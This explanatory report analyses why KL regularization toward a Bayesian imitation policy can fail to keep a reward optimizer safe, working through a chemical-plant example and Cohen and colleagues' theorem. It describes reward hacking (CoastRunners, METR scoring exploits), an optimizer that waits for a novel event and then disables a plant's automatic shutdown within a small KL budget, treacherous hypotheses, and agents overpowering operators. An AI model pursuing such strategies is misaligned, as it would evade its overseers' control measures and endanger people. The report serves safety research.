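# Why KL regularization toward a Bayesian imitation policy can fail to prevent unsafe behavior

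## Reward errors, imitation and the KL penalty

KL regularization is a way of training an artificial agent by reward while holding its behavior close to that of a more familiar system. The agent earns a score for what it does and loses part of that score as its behavior moves away from the familiar system's. A quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance. The best-known use is in training chatbots, where the familiar system is a language model that has learned to predict human text. Scores tend to be wrong in places, and an agent that stays near ordinary human behavior has less opportunity to find those places. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argued that this protection can fail when the familiar system is a learned imitation of people rather than the people themselves. ("RL" is reinforcement learning, the general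 name for training by reward.)

### Policies and proxy rewards

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. For a language model, the history is the text so far and an action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to collect more reward, a number that the designers compute from what happens. This section calls the resulting agent the optimizer.

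A proxy reward is one that only partly matches what its designers want. Nearly all rewards are proxies, because designers want a helpful answer or a well-run race but can compute only a rating from another model or a count of points. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a simple case, a boat-racing game called CoastRunners that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

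The error causes harm at the highest scores. A boat that races normally hits targets on its way, so in ordinary play, scoring points and racing go together. But normal racing can earn only a limited number of points, so a higher score has to come from something else. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR, an organization that tests AI systems, looked for cheating on one set of tasks by reading the runs with abnormally high scores. Many were false alarms, but some had exploited the scoring code. Whether such exploits count as successes can greatly change a model's measured ability. METR (2026) estimated that the length of software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time was about 11 hours if exploits counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

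For far more capable agents, Cohen and colleagues draw on earlier theoretical work to argue that near-maximal reward is a sign of a bad outcome. One result they cite is that when resources are limited, maximizing a few measured features can, in plausible settings, reduce the unmeasured ones without limit. Another is that reward-optimal policies tend to seek power, meaning the ability to accomplish many different goals. A third is that an agent can be nearly certain of maximal long-term reward only if it controls whatever might interrupt that reward, including people. These results rest on assumptions about what actions the agent has available and how well it plans, so they don't make a perfect score on a spelling test a bad sign. Where the assumptions hold, a safety measure has to keep the agent from getting close to maximal reward, which is the KL penalty's role in this argument.

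### KL divergence and its two directions

The base policy is the policy from which the optimizer pays a penalty for departing. To set the penalty one needs a number for how far apart two policies are. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same actions, the KL divergence is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · log( P(a) / Q(a) ),

where the sum runs over all actions a. In words, draw actions from P and take the average log ratio of P's probability to Q's. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits; 1 bit is about 0.693 nats. The quantity also has a reading as evidence. If someone watches actions that in fact come from P, and wonders whether P or Q is producing them, KL(P ‖ Q) is the average amount by which each action shifts the log odds toward the right answer.

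Take two biased coins. Coin A lands tails 10 percent of the time and coin B lands tails once in a thousand throws. Then

KL(A ‖ B) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.999) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.001) = −0.094 + 0.461 = 0.367 nats,

or 0.529 bits. The other direction gives

KL(B ‖ A) = 0.999 · ln(0.999/0.9) + 0.001 · ln(0.001/0.1) = 0.1043 − 0.0046 = 0.0997 nats,

or 0.144 bits. So the order matters, and it matters more as B's tails become rarer. If B lands tails once in a million throws, KL(A ‖ B) rises to 1.06 nats while KL(B ‖ A) barely moves, to 0.105. If B never lands tails, KL(B ‖ A) is still 0.105 nats and KL(A ‖ B) is infinite. That last value is part of the standard definition, which Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) set out in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*: the divergence is infinite whenever the first distribution gives positive probability to something the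 second rules out.

In the coin example, tails can stand for a harmful act, B for the base policy and A for the optimizer. KL(optimizer ‖ base) then looks like a good safety device, because any finite limit on it prevents the optimizer from taking any action that the base policy gives probability zero. Subtracting one set of probabilities from the other would give about 0.1 in all three versions of the example, so it would barely distinguish a rare act from an impossible one.

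However, the KL penalty rules out an action completely only if the base policy gives it zero probability. If the base policy takes an action with probability p > 0, a policy that always takes it has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats from the base policy, which is finite and grows slowly as p shrinks. For a probability of one in a million, the divergence is 13.8 nats.

### A penalty or a budget

Developers apply the divergence in two ways. The commoner one subtracts it from the reward. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives for language models, training seeks the policy that maximizes

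expected reward − β · KL(optimizer ‖ base),

where β sets how much reward one nat costs. Implementations usually spread the penalty over the tokens. Each token adds β times the log of its probability under the optimizer minus the log of its probability under the base policy, and the reward itself typically arrives once, at the end of the answer.

This problem has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. The best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to

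base(y) · exp( reward(y) / β ).

The solution multiplies the base policy's probabilities, so a response with zero probability stays at zero, but any other response can become much more likely. At β = 0.1, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

The alternative is a KL budget, the largest total divergence from the base policy that the optimizer may accumulate over an episode or a lifetime. Training then maximizes reward subject to that cap. In theory the two forms are nearly equivalent, since for a given budget there is a matching β that leads to the same best policy. *ARES* (2025) uses this equivalence to treat a KL penalty as a budget. The two behave differently when nobody knows in advance how much reward is available. Suppose a strategy adds 20 nats of divergence in total. With β at 0.1 the penalty is 2 units of reward, so the optimizer gains from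 the strategy whenever it brings in more than that. Under a budget of 10 nats, the optimizer cannot fully adopt the strategy, however much reward it brings in. Cohen and colleagues switched to a budget in their own experiment because a constant penalty per token no longer restrained their agent once it had found a rewarding enough strategy, and a penalty strong enough to restrain the agent kept it from learning anything.

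Neither form corrects the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL control as a last-resort hedge that limits the damage from a bad proxy reward by limiting how far the policy moves. The paper also notes that some recent large-scale training omits the penalty.

Both forms need a divergence for a whole episode, and this turns out to be a sum over its steps. The probability of a sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities of each action given everything before it. The log of a product is a sum of logs, so the log ratio for the whole sequence is the sum of the log ratios at each step. Averaging over sequences that the optimizer produces gives

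KL over the episode = Σ E[ KL( optimizer's next action ‖ base policy's next action ) ],

where the sum runs over the steps and the average E over the histories that the optimizer itself brings about. For language models the total is impossible to compute exactly, because there are infinitely many possible texts, and developers estimate it from samples; Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use the step-by-step form to make such estimates less noisy. When the agent also receives observations from its surroundings, Cohen and colleagues take the worst case over everything it might observe, so that their budget holds no matter how the world responds.

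The KL penalty depends only on this sum, not on how the divergence is distributed across tokens. A total of 10 nats over a thousand tokens may come from a hundredth of a nat at every token, or almost entirely from the first token. Each step also compares the two policies on a history that already contains the optimizer's earlier departures from the base policy. If the base policy, given that history, predicts similar behavior, then continuing that behavior adds almost nothing to the sum.

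### The Bayesian imitator

The natural base policy is the demonstrator, meaning the people or policy whose actions are available to imitate and whom the designers trust to avoid the bad outcomes in question. The designers need not trust the demonstrator in other respects, since someone who is slow or forgetful may still be someone who would never disable a safety system.

But nobody has the demonstrator's policy in the form of a list of probabilities. Designers have a record of what the demonstrator did, and from the record they build a predictor. The Bayesian imitator is an idealized predictor of this kind. It starts with a collection of hypotheses, each of them a complete policy that the demonstrator might be following, and gives each hypothesis ν a prior weight w(ν), with the weights adding up to 1. After a history h, its probability for the next action a is the weighted average

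ξ(a | h) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(a | h),

where the sum runs over the hypotheses and w(ν | h) is the posterior weight of ν, the probability it holds once the history has been taken into account. When the next action arrives, each weight changes by the rule

w(ν | h, a) = w(ν | h) · ν(a | h) / ξ(a | h).

A hypothesis's weight doubles if it gave the observed action twice the average probability, and falls permanently to zero if it gave the action probability zero. If two hypotheses have given the same probability to every action so far, the ratio of their weights is still its initial value, however long the record.

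A Bayesian imitator learns to predict its demonstrator well. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that if the true demonstrator is among the hypotheses (an assumption called realizability) and has prior weight w, then KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator), summed over any number of steps, is at most ln(1/w). The imitator is a mixture that includes the demonstrator's policy with weight w, so it gives every sequence at least w times the probability that the demonstrator gives it. The log ratio of the demonstrator's probability to the imitator's therefore never exceeds ln(1/w). For a prior weight of one in a thousand, the bound is 6.9 nats for the whole future, so the average error per step must shrink toward zero as the number of steps grows.

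The order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters because the bound averages over actions the demonstrator takes. An action the demonstrator never takes adds nothing to this average, so giving it probability increases the divergence only by leaving slightly less for other actions. If an imitator gives 1 percent to such an action and divides the rest as the demonstrator does, KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator) at that step is −ln(0.99), about 0.01 nats. The reverse divergence, KL(imitator ‖ demonstrator), is infinite. The same applies to ordinary language models, which learn by predicting the next token of human text. As Cohen and colleagues point out, this training is also meant to minimize the divergence from the source of the data to the model.

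### Two small divergences and an infinite one

Safety requires KL(optimizer ‖ demonstrator) to be small. The penalty keeps KL(optimizer ‖ imitator) small, and learning makes KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator) small, but together these do not guarantee that KL(optimizer ‖ demonstrator) is small. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance between two points is at most the sum of their distances to a third.

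Proposition 1 of Cohen and colleagues shows that, for any ε > 0, the optimizer and the demonstrator can each have a KL divergence of at most ε from the base policy while KL(optimizer ‖ demonstrator) is infinite. To prove this for ε no greater than 1, let the demonstrator be a coin that never lands heads, and let the base policy and the optimizer be identical coins that land heads with probability ε/2. If ε = 0.1, that probability is 5 percent. The optimizer's divergence from the base policy is zero because the two coins are identical. The demonstrator's divergence from the base policy is −ln(0.95), or about 0.051 nats, which is below 0.1. But KL(optimizer ‖ demonstrator) is infinite because the optimizer sometimes lands heads and the demonstrator never does.

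This result is modest on its own, because the optimizer in the example doesn't optimize anything. It copies the imitator's mistake at the same rate, so the forbidden action stays rare when ε is small. The proposition does rule out the guarantee that would have followed if KL were an ordinary distance. It leaves open whether an agent trained to maximize reward could take forbidden actions regularly, when the imitator gives them only a small probability, without exceeding a reasonable KL budget.

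An optimizer can be required to stay close, in KL divergence, to a Bayesian imitation of people who would never do a certain thing. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that in unfamiliar situations this requirement may do very little to stop the optimizer from doing it, and proposes a different kind of imitator to regularize toward. The paper dates from 2024 and was published in July 2025 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI).

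## A two-hypothesis imitator worked through with numbers

An agent that maximizes reward can take a forbidden action every time and still stay within a modest KL budget. The example below, invented for this report, uses an imitator with only two hypotheses so that readers can check every number by hand.

### One record and two hypotheses

The demonstrator operates a chemical plant. At each of 1,000 steps so far the demonstrator has taken the cautious action c, which is to follow the safety checklist. The imitator considers two hypotheses:

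- Hypothesis A, with prior weight 1023/1024, is that the demonstrator always takes c.
- Hypothesis B, with prior weight 1/1024, is that the demonstrator takes c until a new alarm sounds, and then carries out plan x.

Plan x is to switch off the automatic shutdown and run the plant at full power, which takes 101 steps. The optimizer's proxy reward counts tonnes produced, so x scores very well. A is true and the demonstrator would never carry out x, but the record doesn't show this because the alarm has never sounded.

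Both hypotheses gave probability 1 to every action in the record. The weights after 1,000 steps are therefore the same as at the start, and a million steps would not change them either. When the alarm first sounds, the imitator gives the first step of x the probability

(1023/1024) · 0 + (1/1024) · 1 = 1/1024.

A long record of cautious actions has no effect on what the two-hypothesis imitator predicts at the step with the alarm, because the imitator allows for the alarm making a difference and a record without alarms gives no evidence about whether it does. The data would affect a predictor that used the rule of succession, a classical formula discussed in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). The formula treats observations as throws of a coin with unknown bias. After n black ravens in a row, it gives the next raven a probability of (n+1)/(n+2) of being black. An imitator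 that used it would give anything other than c a probability of 1/1002 after 1,000 cautious actions, and about one in a million after a million, because it would treat the step with the alarm as one more throw of the same coin.

This imitator is excellent by the usual standard. At the alarm, KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator) is ln(1024/1023), or about 0.001 nats. The total over all time is the same, because once the demonstrator responds to the alarm with c, B's weight falls to zero and the imitator matches the demonstrator exactly from then on.

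### What plan x costs

Now suppose an optimizer acts in the demonstrator's place and always follows x when the alarm sounds. Its first step adds ln 1024 to the KL divergence, which is about 6.93 nats or exactly 10 bits. The imitator then updates on that step. B gave it probability 1 and the imitator gave it 1/1024, so B's weight grows by a factor of 1,024 and reaches 1, while A's falls to 0. The imitator now predicts the rest of plan x with certainty, so the 100 further steps add nothing to the divergence.

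A second imitator gives the next step of x a probability of 1/1024 at every step, regardless of what came before, as if the demonstrator sometimes made random errors. It is no more likely than the first imitator to begin x, but the 100 further steps add 100 · 6.93, or about 693 nats, to the KL divergence. A KL limit of 10 nats allows the whole plan under the first imitator but less than two steps of it under the second.

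The KL divergence stays small because of a general property of Bayesian mixtures. A mixture gives any sequence at least w times the probability that a hypothesis with prior weight w gives it. This inequality, which Hutter (2007) calls dominance in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, is behind the imitator's fast learning, and it holds for every hypothesis in the collection, true or false. An optimizer can therefore follow any hypothesis for any length of time with a total KL divergence of at most ln(1/w).

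The optimizer need not switch every time. If it begins x with probability q and otherwise takes c, its divergence from the imitator is

q · ln(1024q) + (1 − q) · ln( 1024(1 − q)/1023 ).

The optimizer can avoid any further KL penalty after this. If it began x, the imitator assigns probability 1 to B, and if it took c, the imitator assigns probability 1 to A. In both cases the optimizer can keep doing what the imitator predicts.

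| Chance of beginning x | Multiple of the imitator's chance | KL(optimizer ‖ imitator), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1024 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.014 |
| 10% | 102 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 512 | 2.77 |
| 90% | 922 | 5.91 |
| 100% | 1,024 | 6.93 |

So a KL divergence of about a third of a nat is enough to make the plan a hundred times more likely. Replacing the KL budget with a penalty gives a similar result. With β at 0.1, the penalty for switching entirely from c to x is 0.69 units of reward. If x yields one unit more reward than c, the best policy under the penalty begins x about 96 percent of the time.

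KL(optimizer ‖ demonstrator) is infinite in every row of the table, so any finite limit on it would have ruled out the plan.

Before the alarm, both hypotheses give c probability 1, so any other action would incur an infinite penalty and the optimizer has to take c. Taking c incurs no penalty, so the whole KL budget remains when the alarm sounds. Cohen and colleagues describe this strategy more generally, saying that when the task isn't urgent, an agent can imitate the base policy until something new happens and only then start to optimize.

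### Evidence from the wrong source

The last 100 steps add nothing to the KL penalty only because the imitator counts the first step of x as evidence about the demonstrator, even though the optimizer, not the demonstrator, took that step.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyzes this kind of mistake with a small game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model is trained on the expert's choices. The model then has to choose without that information, so it picks a box at random. If it treats its own pick like one of the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in that box, when the real chance is one half. The paper's remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which in the study of causation means changes made from outside the process being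 studied. An intervention can change beliefs about its effects, but not about earlier causes.

In the plant, this remedy would keep B's weight at 1/1024 however many steps of x the optimizer took. Every step would add 6.93 nats to the KL penalty, as with the slipping hand, and the total would be far too large for plan x to be worthwhile.

However, the remedy also increases the KL penalty for good behavior. Suppose the imitator gives equal weight to two sound shutdown procedures, each 100 steps long and different from the other at every step. With an ordinary Bayesian imitator, the optimizer incurs a total penalty of ln 2, about 0.69 nats, for following one of them. If the imitator learns nothing from the optimizer's actions, the penalty is ln 2 at every step, or about 69 nats in total. A KL limit high enough to allow that would also allow the first ten steps of x. The Bayesian imitator that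 Cohen and colleagues study does learn from all past actions, including the optimizer's.

### Sampling and optimizing

The failure has two causes. First, in a new situation, a careful imitator has to assign some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because it lacks the evidence to rule them out. Second, an optimizer finds these actions and makes them likely.

The imitator's humility does little harm here without the optimizer. Suppose the imitator runs the plant alone, drawing each action at random from its probabilities. When the alarm first sounds, it begins x with probability 1/1024 and would then finish the plan. Otherwise it takes c, which reduces B's weight to zero, so later alarms add no risk. By dominance, the imitator gives "c forever" a probability of at least 1023/1024, so the chance that it ever does anything else is at most 1/1024. The optimizer, with the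 same imitator as its base policy and an allowed KL divergence of 6.93 nats, carries out x every time.

A 1 in 1,024 chance of x would still be too high if x could destroy a city. Reducing the weight on B lowers that chance proportionally, but the optimizer's KL divergence from the imitator grows only with the logarithm of one over the weight. At a weight of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, sampling x is about a thousand times less likely, while the optimizer's KL divergence only doubles, to 13.9 nats. At 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion, it is 20.8 nats.

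One can therefore consistently distrust the KL penalty and still trust plain imitation. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that advanced imitators of people would probably not cause human extinction. They reason that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be an extremely poor imitation, and an advanced imitator is likely to be a good one. Their argument covers only a system that predicts and samples, so it doesn't show that a second system would be safe if it searched for reward among the actions the first one predicts are unlikely.

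The optimizer also has to find the plan. An agent that learns only by trial and error, starting from the imitator's behavior, would begin x about once in every 1,024 first alarms, and in a short training run it might never discover that x leads to higher reward. An agent that can work out the consequences of x in advance doesn't need to try it first. The example therefore describes capable planners better than weak learners.

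### Whether hypothesis B is contrived

B looks contrived, because an imitator seems to have no reason to give any weight to the idea that a person who has followed the checklist 1,000 times will sabotage the plant when a bell rings. Cohen and Hutter themselves make a similar objection in answering a different argument, where they call a model that acts like a human in most contexts and optimally for some goal in a few special ones "curiously cumbersome".

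B deserves a low weight for that reason, but a zero weight is another matter. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* explains, a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so anything possible needs a positive prior. And plenty of hypotheses with B's form are true. "Follows the checklist until the alarm sounds, then evacuates" probably describes most real operators. An imitator that excluded every hypothesis of this form could never learn to evacuate. To exclude B alone, it would have to know that x is bad, and all it has is a record of actions. (The pessimistic imitator that Cohen and colleagues propose can keep B in play and still give x probability zero, because A does.)

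Nelson Goodman's "grue" is the philosophical version of this problem. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) compares the hypothesis that all emeralds are green with the hypothesis that those found until 2020 are green and those found later are blue. Emeralds found before 2020 supported both equally well. Simplicity seems to favor the first, although even that depends on which words count as basic. Emeralds found since 2020 have also been green, which rules out the second hypothesis but not the same hypothesis with a later date. Likewise, one recorded alarm that the demonstrator answered with c would eliminate B but not a hypothesis about a different alarm. Designers can collect demonstrations for the surprises they think of, but hypotheses about other surprises would remain.

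A broad collection will contain many such hypotheses. Suppose there are a thousand, each with a weight of one in a million and a different plan for the same alarm. Sampling picks among them without regard to reward, and most of the plans may be pointless rather than dangerous. An optimizer can compare all thousand and follow the one with the highest reward, using 13.8 nats of KL divergence.

Researchers disagree about how much weight the bad hypotheses would have in a realistic imitator. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano debated this in 2021 with Michael Cohen, the KL paper's first author, in comments on Cohen's forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. They were discussing a hypothesis related to B but more sinister, which contains a scheming agent that predicts people correctly until a good moment to deviate. Christiano said he would not be surprised if the honest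 model took 100 bits more to specify than a treacherous one. Under a prior based on length, the treacherous model would then have 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight. Cohen guessed that the honest model is shorter, since a treacherous model has to compute the truth and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a part of a program is not always simpler than the whole.

If Christiano is right, even sampling from the imitator is unsafe. The alarm example assumes, as Cohen expects, that the true hypothesis is the simpler one and has nearly all the weight, yet the optimizer can still carry out its plan with a KL divergence of 6.93 nats. An extremely long description of B could protect the plant. Under a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of description, an exception that takes 200 extra bits to state would require about 139 nats, well beyond the KL budgets considered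 here. The objection therefore depends on how briefly someone can describe a new situation and a high-reward plan for it. Those description lengths appear in Cohen and colleagues' general bound.

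## A theorem for an imitator that considers every computer program

In the plant example, plan x used 6.93 nats because hypothesis B had an invented prior weight of 1/1024. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues doesn't need an invented weight, because its imitator considers every computer program that could be generating the demonstrator's actions and gives shorter programs more weight. The weight of a bad hypothesis then depends on how short a program for it can be.

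### Programs as hypotheses

This imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the early 1960s. Each hypothesis is a program that takes the history so far as input, may use random coin flips, and outputs the next symbol. A program of ℓ bits has prior weight 2^−ℓ, so ten extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024.

For the weights to add up to 1, no program can be the beginning of another, and every infinite string of bits must begin with some program. A toy language whose only programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111 meets both conditions, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A program's weight is the chance of producing it by flipping a fair coin for each bit and stopping as soon as the bits form a program.

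Some programs run forever without producing a symbol, so the probabilities a hypothesis gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. No general procedure can identify all of these programs, which makes the exact mixture impossible to compute. A computer can approximate it by running more programs for longer. The estimates approach the true values, but the calculation doesn't show how close they are.

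The theorem measures simplicity by description length K, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies a thing. A program specifies a number by printing it, a function by computing it, and a set by outputting 1 for members and 0 for everything else. The number 2^1000 has 302 digits but a small K, while most numbers of that size have a K of about a thousand bits. K depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, because a program can begin with a translator from the other language.

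### What the theorem guarantees

The agent alternates between taking actions and receiving observations, and trusted people chose the first k actions. The imitator, ξ, is a mixture over programs with the prior just described, and it predicts actions. A second mixture with the same prior predicts observations, and the optimizer uses it as a model of the world.

A utility function U gives every complete history of m steps a score between 0 and 1. It represents the proxy reward over the agent's whole lifetime. The value of a policy is its expected score under the world model, given the history so far, and V* is the highest value that any policy can approach.

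An event E is a set of histories. Cohen and colleagues give the example of the set of histories after which the agent's next action will probably send an email to the White House. E is unprecedented in a given history if no earlier stage of that history belonged to E.

Now suppose that an unprecedented event E occurs after history h. According to Theorem 1, for any target v below V*, some policy π has a value above v and

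KL(π ‖ ξ) ≤ K(U) + K(E) + K( v · P(h) ) + d bits,

where P(h) is the probability that the world model gave to the observations so far. The constant d is the length of some fixed code, enough to implement a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. It is the same for every event, time and horizon. The divergence covers every action from the event to the end of the agent's lifetime, under whatever observations make it largest.

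The right-hand side of the bound does not depend on the demonstrator, so the bound is the same even if the demonstrator would never act as π does.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists. An agent that maximizes value after E within a KL budget may choose a different policy, but it gets at least as much value as any policy the budget allows. So if the budget is as large as the right-hand side, the agent's value exceeds v, which can be close to the maximum.

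### The proof

The proof constructs, for every hypothesis about the demonstrator, a partner that makes the same predictions until E and then optimizes.

1. Take any program s in the imitator's collection. Write a twin program that checks the history for E. If E has not happened, the twin runs s. If E has happened, the twin searches for a policy with a value above v and follows it.

2. The twin consists of s, code that recognizes E, code that computes U, a number that tells the search when to stop, and the fixed code. It is therefore at most Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · P(h)) + d bits longer than s, and its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the weight of s.

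3. Before E occurs, s and its twin give every action the same probability. No record of earlier actions can favor one over the other, so at the moment of E the ratio of their weights is still at least 2^−Δ.

4. Do the same for every program. The posterior weights of the originals add up to 1, so the posterior weights of the twins add up to at least 2^−Δ. Each twin contains the code of its original, so two different originals never have the same twin.

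5. After E, all the twins follow the same policy π. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of later actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that π gives it. The log ratio is at most Δ bits for every sequence, so its average, the KL divergence, is at most Δ bits too.

In the plant example, hypothesis B was a twin of hypothesis A, with the alarm as E and a Δ of 10 bits. But B contained a fixed plan, whereas the theorem's twins search for the best one.

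The twin can act near-optimally in a complicated world even though its program is short and contains no facts about that world. It receives the whole history as input, and its search applies Bayes' rule to that history to work out which actions lead to reward. A longer history therefore gives the twin more information without lengthening its code.

Cohen and colleagues state the theorem's bound as the sum of the four terms, Δ, divided by log 2. If the logarithm is natural and the divergence is in nats, the bound is 1.44Δ nats. The inequality between probabilities in their proof gives a bound of Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, so the stated theorem is still true but its bound is about twice as large as it needs to be. With base-2 logarithms, log 2 is 1 and the two bounds are equal.

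### The target value

The third term, K(v · P(h)), comes from a problem with the twin's search, which has to stop when it finds a policy worth more than v. Calculating a policy's value requires dividing by P(h), the probability of the past observations, and a program can only approximate P(h) from below. Dividing by an estimate that is too low makes a policy look better than it is, so the search could stop too early.

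The proof avoids the division by using the value multiplied by P(h), which a program can also approximate from below. Once the estimate passes a target, the true figure must have passed it too. The search's target is therefore v · P(h), and the twin's code has to include this number.

The value v only has to be close to V*, so the program can use a rounded number as its target. An exact target could make the twin enormous, because P(h) is the probability of one particular stream of observations, and writing it out exactly might take as many bits as the stream itself. Suppose that V* · P(h) is 0.000000734912… and the program's target is 0.00000073. Then v is 99.3 percent of V*, and the target takes two digits plus a count of the zeros in front of them.

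In binary, the count of zeros is roughly the information content of the observations, the number of bits the world model would need to encode them. For observations with a gigabyte of information, the count is about 8 billion. A standard code for whole numbers, which also marks where the number ends, encodes this count in 43 bits. Seven more binary digits keep v within 1 percent of V*, so the third term is about 50 bits plus a small constant. This term grows with the logarithm of the history's information content. Cohen and colleagues note that any simple pattern in how well the mixture predicts could make it smaller.

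### A worked total

These estimates of the bound assume that the agent's record has either a million steps and a gigabyte of information, or a million times as much of both. The figures for U, E and d are guesses.

| Term | A million steps, bits | A trillion steps, bits |
|---|---|---|
| K(U), adding up rewards to a fixed horizon | 100 | 100 |
| K(E), a simple event that has not happened yet | 60 | 61 |
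| K(v · P(h)), the rounded target | 50 | 70 |
| d, search and Bayes' rule | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,210 | 1,231 |

The totals are 839 and 853 nats. If d were 5,000 bits, the first total would be about 3,600 nats.

These numbers are far above a budget of 10 or 20 nats, so with this choice of d, the theorem doesn't show whether such a budget would be safe. It gives an upper limit on the divergence the optimizer needs. The real requirement may be much lower, because the proof uses only the twins and leaves out every other program that supports a high-reward plan. Plan x, with its 10 bits, is one dangerous plan that needs no search.

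A total of 839 nats is small for an agent that takes many actions. Over a million actions, a limit of a thousandth of a nat per action allows 1,000 nats, which is more than enough. Over a trillion actions, a limit of less than a billionth of a nat per action would be enough. A designer who considers only how small the per-action limit is will therefore allow the whole policy once the agent runs for long enough.

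A penalty has a similar weakness. With β at 0.1, a divergence of 839 nats reduces the objective by about 84 units of reward, but only once. If the new policy earns an extra unit of reward every hundred steps, the gain offsets the penalty after about 8,400 steps.

### Why more demonstrations barely help

Collecting more data improves the imitator's predictions, as its learning bound guarantees, but under Theorem 1 it hardly changes the KL budget that suffices for near-maximal reward, so it gives designers little reason to allow a larger one. The number of demonstrations k does not appear in the theorem's bound. Cohen and colleagues conclude that more training matters only by making unprecedented events more complex. If one rounds the target as above, the third term also grows with the record, but a millionfold increase adds only 20 bits.

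The optimizer can save its whole budget for the event E by imitating exactly until then, as it did in the plant. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the lifetime divergence is the divergence before E plus the expected divergence after it, and exact imitation makes the first term zero. Waiting is worthwhile when the reward missed before E is small compared with the reward available afterwards.

How long the optimizer has to wait depends on how soon something new and simple happens. Cohen and colleagues prove in Proposition 2 that, in any environment, the description length of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly with the length of the history than every computable function that tends to infinity. For example, it eventually falls below the logarithm of the time, and even below the logarithm of that logarithm.

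The proof uses the event that the history has reached T steps. This event first occurs at step T, and describing it takes about as many bits as describing T. So the simplest event still to come is at most about as complex as the simplest number larger than the present time. Short programs can print gigantic numbers, such as 10 to the power of 10 billion, so there is always a simple number ahead. A. K. Zvonkin and Leonid Levin proved in 1970 how slowly this smallest complexity grows as time passes.

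The proposition has limited practical meaning because it sets no deadline. Ten to the power of 10 billion has a short description, but an agent that waits for that step will never act. A cruder argument gives a deadline, since for any time t, a power of two lies between t and 2t. After a million steps, the next power of two is 2^20, or 1,048,576, so the optimizer has to wait fewer than 50,000 steps. The exponent 20 takes 9 bits in the code used above. After a trillion steps, the next power is 2^40, whose exponent takes 10 bits. So even if the optimizer waits at most t more steps after time t, the length of the event's description grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the logarithm of t.

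This also shows that the theorem requires little novelty, since nothing surprising has to happen in the world. A twin that imitates the demonstrator until step 1,048,576 and then optimizes is like the hypothesis that emeralds will change color on a certain date. Demonstrations from before that step cannot refute the twin, however varied they are.

Cohen and colleagues offer an everyday comparison. The simplest event that happened to you for the first time last month is probably harder to describe than the simplest new event in your second month of life, but the difference is modest given how much you experienced in between. They also note that developers of self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. These examples are closer to what engineers would call a new situation, but they are analogies, and the slow growth in Proposition 2 comes from the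 clock.

### What the argument assumes

Theorem 1 is about programs and probabilities, so we need further premises to conclude from it that a KL-regularized agent would be dangerous. Some of those premises are better supported than others.

One is that near-optimal behavior has a short description. In the theorem this is true almost by construction, because "search for the best policy" is a short instruction. But description length doesn't measure running time. The search in the proof would try out policies in a world model made of all programs, which no physical computer could finish. An imitator with limited computing power could not use that twin and would need a faster approximation, whose code might be far longer. Still, a dangerous plan, like plan x, can be fast and brief without being found by a search. For real systems, then, the relevant length is that of the shortest description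 the imitator could run. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their language-model experiment didn't test whether high-reward policies are simple because they are optimal.

The reward also has to be simple, or the agent has to observe it. If rewards arrive as part of the observations, U only adds them up, and the search can learn from the history what produces them. If a separate neural network scores the agent's behavior and the scores don't appear in the history, U has to include that network, which may take billions of bits to describe. The bound still holds in that case, but it is useless. The optimizer may still find a brief plan that the network happens to score highly.

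The argument also assumes that near-maximal reward is unsafe. Cohen and colleagues base this premise on the earlier results about imperfect rewards. They suppose that an agent can achieve such reward permanently only by strategies like overpowering its operators and setting its own reward to the maximum. If some harmless strategy did equally well, the theorem would show only that the optimizer can stop behaving like the demonstrator, perhaps by playing perfect chess.

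The optimizer must also be able to recognize the strategy. In LessWrong comments on the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter argued that an agent able to extrapolate past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behavior to it too, so imitation may be no more limited than reinforcement learning. Another replied that reward extrapolates further, because people can say in advance that they would reward winning a game of chess or curing malaria, even if they would not have taken the same steps themselves.

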